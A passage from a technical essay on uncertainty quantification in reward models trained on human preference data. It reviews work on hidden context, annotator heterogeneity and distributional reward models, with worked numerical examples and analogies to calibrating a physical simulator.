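Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B with probability 0.9, and the other 40% prefer A with probability 0.1. A randomly chosen annotator then picks A with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, so the fitted reward difference is log(0.58/0.42) = 0.32. After 10,000 comparisons, the standard deviation of this estimate is 1/√(10,000 × 0.58 × 0.42), or about 0.02. The reward differences for the two groups are +2.2 and −2.2, both more than 90 standard deviations from the estimate.

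Calibrating the machine with friction gave a similarly narrow, wrong posterior when the engineer left out the discrepancy. But the machine has a true efficiency, whereas these annotators share no single reward difference. The model also predicts the correct probability for the next label from a random annotator, so its ECE on such pairs is zero. A penalty based on a standard deviation of 0.02 would hardly lower A's score, even though 40% of people strongly prefer B.

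### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gave the first detailed treatment of this problem. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, instructions or mood.

With unlimited data and every pair of answers compared equally often, an ordinary reward model provably ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats each of the others. An answer's rank therefore depends on which other answers are in the data. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone always chooses according to their ranking. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, so its average is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 0.7. The model so trained ranks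 B above A, but it would rank A above B if C were not in the data.

If the developer collects only comparisons between A and B, A's fitted reward is 0.41 higher than B's. If she collects all three pairs equally often, B's is 0.31 higher than A's. With enough data, both estimates have tiny standard deviations. Similarly, the slope fitted to the machine depended on the range of efforts at which the engineer took measurements. The voting rule also gives annotators a reason to lie, because the 60% could return A to first place by claiming to prefer C to B.

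A developer might prefer to rank answers by their average value to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry fit gives this ranking if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer's value. In general, though, no method can recover the ranking from comparisons alone. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention a grant for low-income families. Suppose that mentioning the grant makes the answer 1 point worse for 80% of students, because it wastes their time, and 10 points better for the other 20%. The average gain is 1.2 points, yet 80% of the labels favor the answer that leaves the grant out. If the gain were 3 points instead of 10, the average would be −0.2 and the labels would be the same.

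### Two sets of instructions in one dataset

To test this on real preferences, Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Half of its labels mark the more helpful of two replies, and the other half mark the more harmless. Training on both halves together hides which instruction the annotator was following.

One experiment compared ordinary reward models with two kinds that output a distribution of values for each reply. One kind gives a mean and a variance, and the other gives probabilities for a fixed list of values. The test prompts were jailbreaks, which are designed to get a harmful reply out of a chatbot, and each came with one safe and one harmful reply. The "cautious" versions of both kinds rank replies by the 1st percentile of each reply's distribution instead of its mean.

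| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

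The distributions seem to contain useful information about the conflict, since caution lowers the rate of harmful choices by 10 to 19 percentage points. Part of that gain only makes up for both new models doing worse than the ordinary one when ranking by the mean. Compared with the ordinary model, the cautious versions lowered the rate of harmful choices by 5 and 12 percentage points and lost about 2 points of accuracy on helpfulness.

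They also measured what share of the variation in value the replies themselves explain, and attributed the rest to hidden context. For the mean-and-variance model, this share was 0.89 on the helpful labels, 0.77 on the harmless ones and 0.53 on both together. For the other model, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models give a lower share when the instructions are mixed, as they should. But the first model gives 0.53 on mixed instructions and the second gives 0.53 on the harmless labels alone, so a developer with only one dataset could not tell from the share whether hidden context had affected the labels.

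### What the variance represents

In the mean-and-variance model, the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The variance describes how much an answer's value differs between contexts, so it doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulates. Siththaranjan and colleagues say explicitly that it does not measure uncertainty from limited data.

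The formula depends only on the ratio of the mean difference to the combined spread, so a preference rate of 58% fits a difference of 0.2 with a spread of 1 as well as a difference of 2 with a spread of 10. Comparing more answers helps. Three answers have three means and three variances, but shifting all the means or rescaling the means and spreads together changes no probability, which leaves four unknowns and only three preference rates. With five answers, there are eight unknowns and ten rates. Estimating those rates directly requires many labels for each pair, but preference datasets often have only one. The network then has to rely on labels from similar pairs, so the estimated variance depends heavily on which pairs it treats as similar.

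Ratings are more informative than comparisons in this respect. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) trains a network on numerical ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and coherence, and the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each. The paper interprets the variance as aleatoric uncertainty and uses the disagreement among three such networks to estimate epistemic uncertainty. But the fitted variance also includes the network's own errors. If ratings of similar answers have a variance of 1 and the predicted mean is off by 1, the best-fitting variance is 2. Similarly, the estimated noise in the cell-migration model without a discrepancy rose to absorb the misfit.

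Lou and colleagues tried two training losses. One is the likelihood of the ratings. The other draws a reward from the predicted distribution and takes its squared distance from the rating R, which on average equals

(μ − R)² + σ².

This is smallest when σ is zero, so the second loss pushes the network to predict no spread. The paper therefore uses the likelihood version to study uncertainty. The second loss gave the better benchmark score, 92.9 on RewardBench compared with 91.7 for the likelihood, so the headline score belongs to a model whose variance means little.

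The likelihood version gave much larger variances for arithmetic problems, which served as examples of unfamiliar data. Filtering by uncertainty also helped when fine-tuning a language model on pairs ranked by the reward model. Using all the pairs worked badly, but keeping the half with the lowest uncertainty gave better results than a reward model made to suit that language model. However, nothing in the loss makes the variance grow on unfamiliar data, so it might not grow for other kinds of unusual answers.

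### Learning a variance from comparisons

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, return to ordinary comparisons. Their network gives each answer a normal distribution of rewards, and they average the Bradley-Terry probability over both distributions:

p(y preferred to y′) = E[σ(z)], where z is normal with mean μ − μ′ and variance s² + s′².

Here s and s′ are the two standard deviations. They argue that training gives this variance a natural meaning, because a smaller variance raises the likelihood of a label the model predicts correctly, and a larger variance raises the likelihood of one it predicts wrongly. This is true of each label separately, but if people choose the first answer 58% of the time and the model predicts 58%, the two effects cancel exactly, whatever the variance. A mean difference of 0.32 with no spread fits that pair as well as a mean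 difference of 1 with a spread of about 4.7.

Sun and colleagues measure an answer's uncertainty by how much its distribution overlaps, on average, with those of other answers. They don't use s directly because they find that a given spread matters less when the means are far apart. For two distributions with s = 1, the overlap is 1 if the means are equal and 0.14 if they are 4 apart. This is a problem for a penalty based on uncertainty, because if most answers have a mean near 0, an answer that the model wrongly scores at 4 counts as unusually certain and gets a smaller penalty than the ordinary ones.

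Their test of aleatoric uncertainty has a related weakness. As they reversed more of the training labels, the average overlap rose until half were reversed and then fell, as they had hoped. However, noisier labels also pull the means together, so an ordinary reward model with a fixed spread of 1 for every answer should show the same pattern. The spread of an ensemble did not follow this pattern, but that is hardly a failure, because an ensemble is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty. The overlap was higher on math, law, Chinese and Japanese text than on familiar chat. The means could explain this too, if the model gives unfamiliar answers similar scores.

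The method still did well in reinforcement learning. A 3-billion-parameter language model trained with it reached a maximum win rate of 54.7% against GPT-4o's replies, compared with 49.1% for an ordinary reward model and 50.3% for the best ensemble rule. Its win rate peaked after 960 steps, compared with 640 for the ordinary reward model and 896 for the ensemble. Penalising s worked less well than penalising the overlap, which is further reason to doubt that the learned variance was responsible for the improvement.

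A single normal distribution would also fit the two groups of annotators poorly. Their average reward difference is 0.44 and the standard deviation between people is 2.2, so the distribution would peak near indifference, although no annotator is near indifferent. Hahami and colleagues mention a method by Dorka that fits quantiles instead and can represent several peaks.

### Intervals that allow for different annotators

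Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, do change the choice model. In their version, an annotator with characteristics x prefers y to y′ with probability

σ(s(x) · (r(y) − r(y′))).

Annotators share the reward r but differ in the scale s(x). An annotator with a large scale reliably chooses the better answer, one with a scale of zero chooses at random, and one with a negative scale tends to choose the worse answer.

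Doubling s and halving r would change nothing, so part of s has to be fixed in advance. Liu and colleagues write s as a known function of x plus a weighted sum of other characteristics, and estimate only the weights. They also assume that the reward is linear in known features, as a Bayesian last layer does, that the comparisons are independent, and that the data vary enough to determine all the weights. They prove that if the estimation starts close enough to the truth, the estimates become normally distributed around the true values as the data grow. The resulting intervals for the reward include the uncertainty about s, so they are wider than if s were known.

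For the pair A and B, this model can fit the two groups perfectly. If the developer fixes the larger group's scale at 1, the reward difference is +2.2 and the smaller group gets a scale of −1. Fixing the smaller group's scale at 1 instead reverses the signs, so the reward difference is −2.2 and the larger group gets −1. The group whose scale she fixes is therefore right by definition, and the other group counts as irrational. The model also can't describe people who agree about some answers and disagree about others, because it applies one scale to every comparison a person makes.

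The paper reports coverage, which papers on reward models rarely do. In simulations with three reward weights and two scale weights, nominal 95% intervals for the weights contained the true values 95.8%, 94.8% and 95.2% of the time with 200, 400 and 600 comparisons. For the rewards of four test answers, coverage was between 92% and 94% with 200 comparisons and about 95% with 600. But the simulated annotators followed exactly the model that the method assumes, so these results don't show how good coverage would be if that model were wrong. Similarly, an engineer would get good coverage from the straight-line simulator if the machine had no friction.

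Liu and colleagues then used PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, which they turned into 42,306 comparisons. They used 2,048 features from a 1.3-billion-parameter language model. Their estimates suggest that annotators aged 55 to 64 choose more consistently with the shared reward than the baseline age group, with a difference in scale of 0.283 and an interval from 0.277 to 0.289. That interval is probably too narrow, because the theory treats comparisons as independent evidence even when several come from one person's ratings of the same set of answers. If someone rates A above B and B above C, for example, the label for A against C is already determined.

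When comparing two answers, they add the variances of the two rewards, on the grounds that different language models wrote the answers. But both rewards use the same estimated weights, so the interval for their difference needs the joint calculation, as with a Bayesian last layer.

They also tested best-of-n using the lower end of each reward's interval instead of the estimate, with another reward model as the judge. This raised the judge's average score in 17 of 20 settings, by at most about 3%. Going from 40 to 128 answers lowered the score from 294.7 to 244.3 with plain best-of-n and from 299.8 to 249.7 with the lower bounds. The lower bounds helped by about the same small amount throughout, so they didn't slow the decline. The experiment has no version that uses the same scale for every annotator, so it doesn't show whether modelling the annotators contributed.

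### Could a reward model have a discrepancy term?

A more flexible choice model would add a discrepancy, as Kennedy and O'Hagan do for simulators. For annotator j, the log odds of preferring y to y′ would be

r(y) − r(y′) + δⱼ(y, y′).

In the two-group example, r could be the average over people, which gives a difference of 0.44. δ would then be +1.76 for the larger group and −2.64 for the smaller one. As in physical calibration, the data alone can't separate r from δ.

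Repeated labels from different people determine the overall preference rate for each pair, which is enough to detect some failures of the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the larger of two groups has rewards of 4.4, 2.2 and 0 for A, B and C, and the smaller group has the reverse. Overall, people then prefer A to B 58% of the time and B to C 58% of the time. From these rates, Bradley-Terry predicts that people prefer A to C 66% of the time, but the true rate is 60%. Detecting that gap takes around a thousand labels on each of the three pairs, and it tells the developer only that the model is wrong. She can't detect the groups from labels on A and B alone, because two different annotators agree 51% of the time whether the population is split or each person chooses A over B with 58% probability.

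Knowing which annotator gave each label is far more informative. If the same person judges A and B twice, deciding afresh each time, her two labels agree 82% of the time in the split population and 51% in the uniform one. A hundred people answering twice would be enough to distinguish the two populations. In practice people remember their answers, so a developer would use several similar pairs, and PRISM has about 28 comparisons per person. Liu and colleagues cite several methods that use identities to fit a separate reward model for each annotator, but say that these methods don't quantify the uncertainty in their reward estimates. Their own scale s(x) is equivalent to restricting δ to (s(x) − 1)(r(y) − r(y′)), which is zero whenever the shared rewards are equal.

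**A prior on the error** is the only one of these that helps when all annotators make the same mistake. Suppose a developer believes that people overrate long answers. She could require δ to be zero for answers of equal length and to favour the longer answer otherwise. Comparisons between equally long answers would then identify r, much as assuming no friction losses at very low effort identified the machine's efficiency. Sun and colleagues describe a similar method, ODIN, which trains one output for length and another for quality. To extend r to answers of different lengths, the developer also has to assume that extra length has no value of its own. If readers do benefit from some of it, the model will count that benefit as annotator error and still fit the comparisons just as well.
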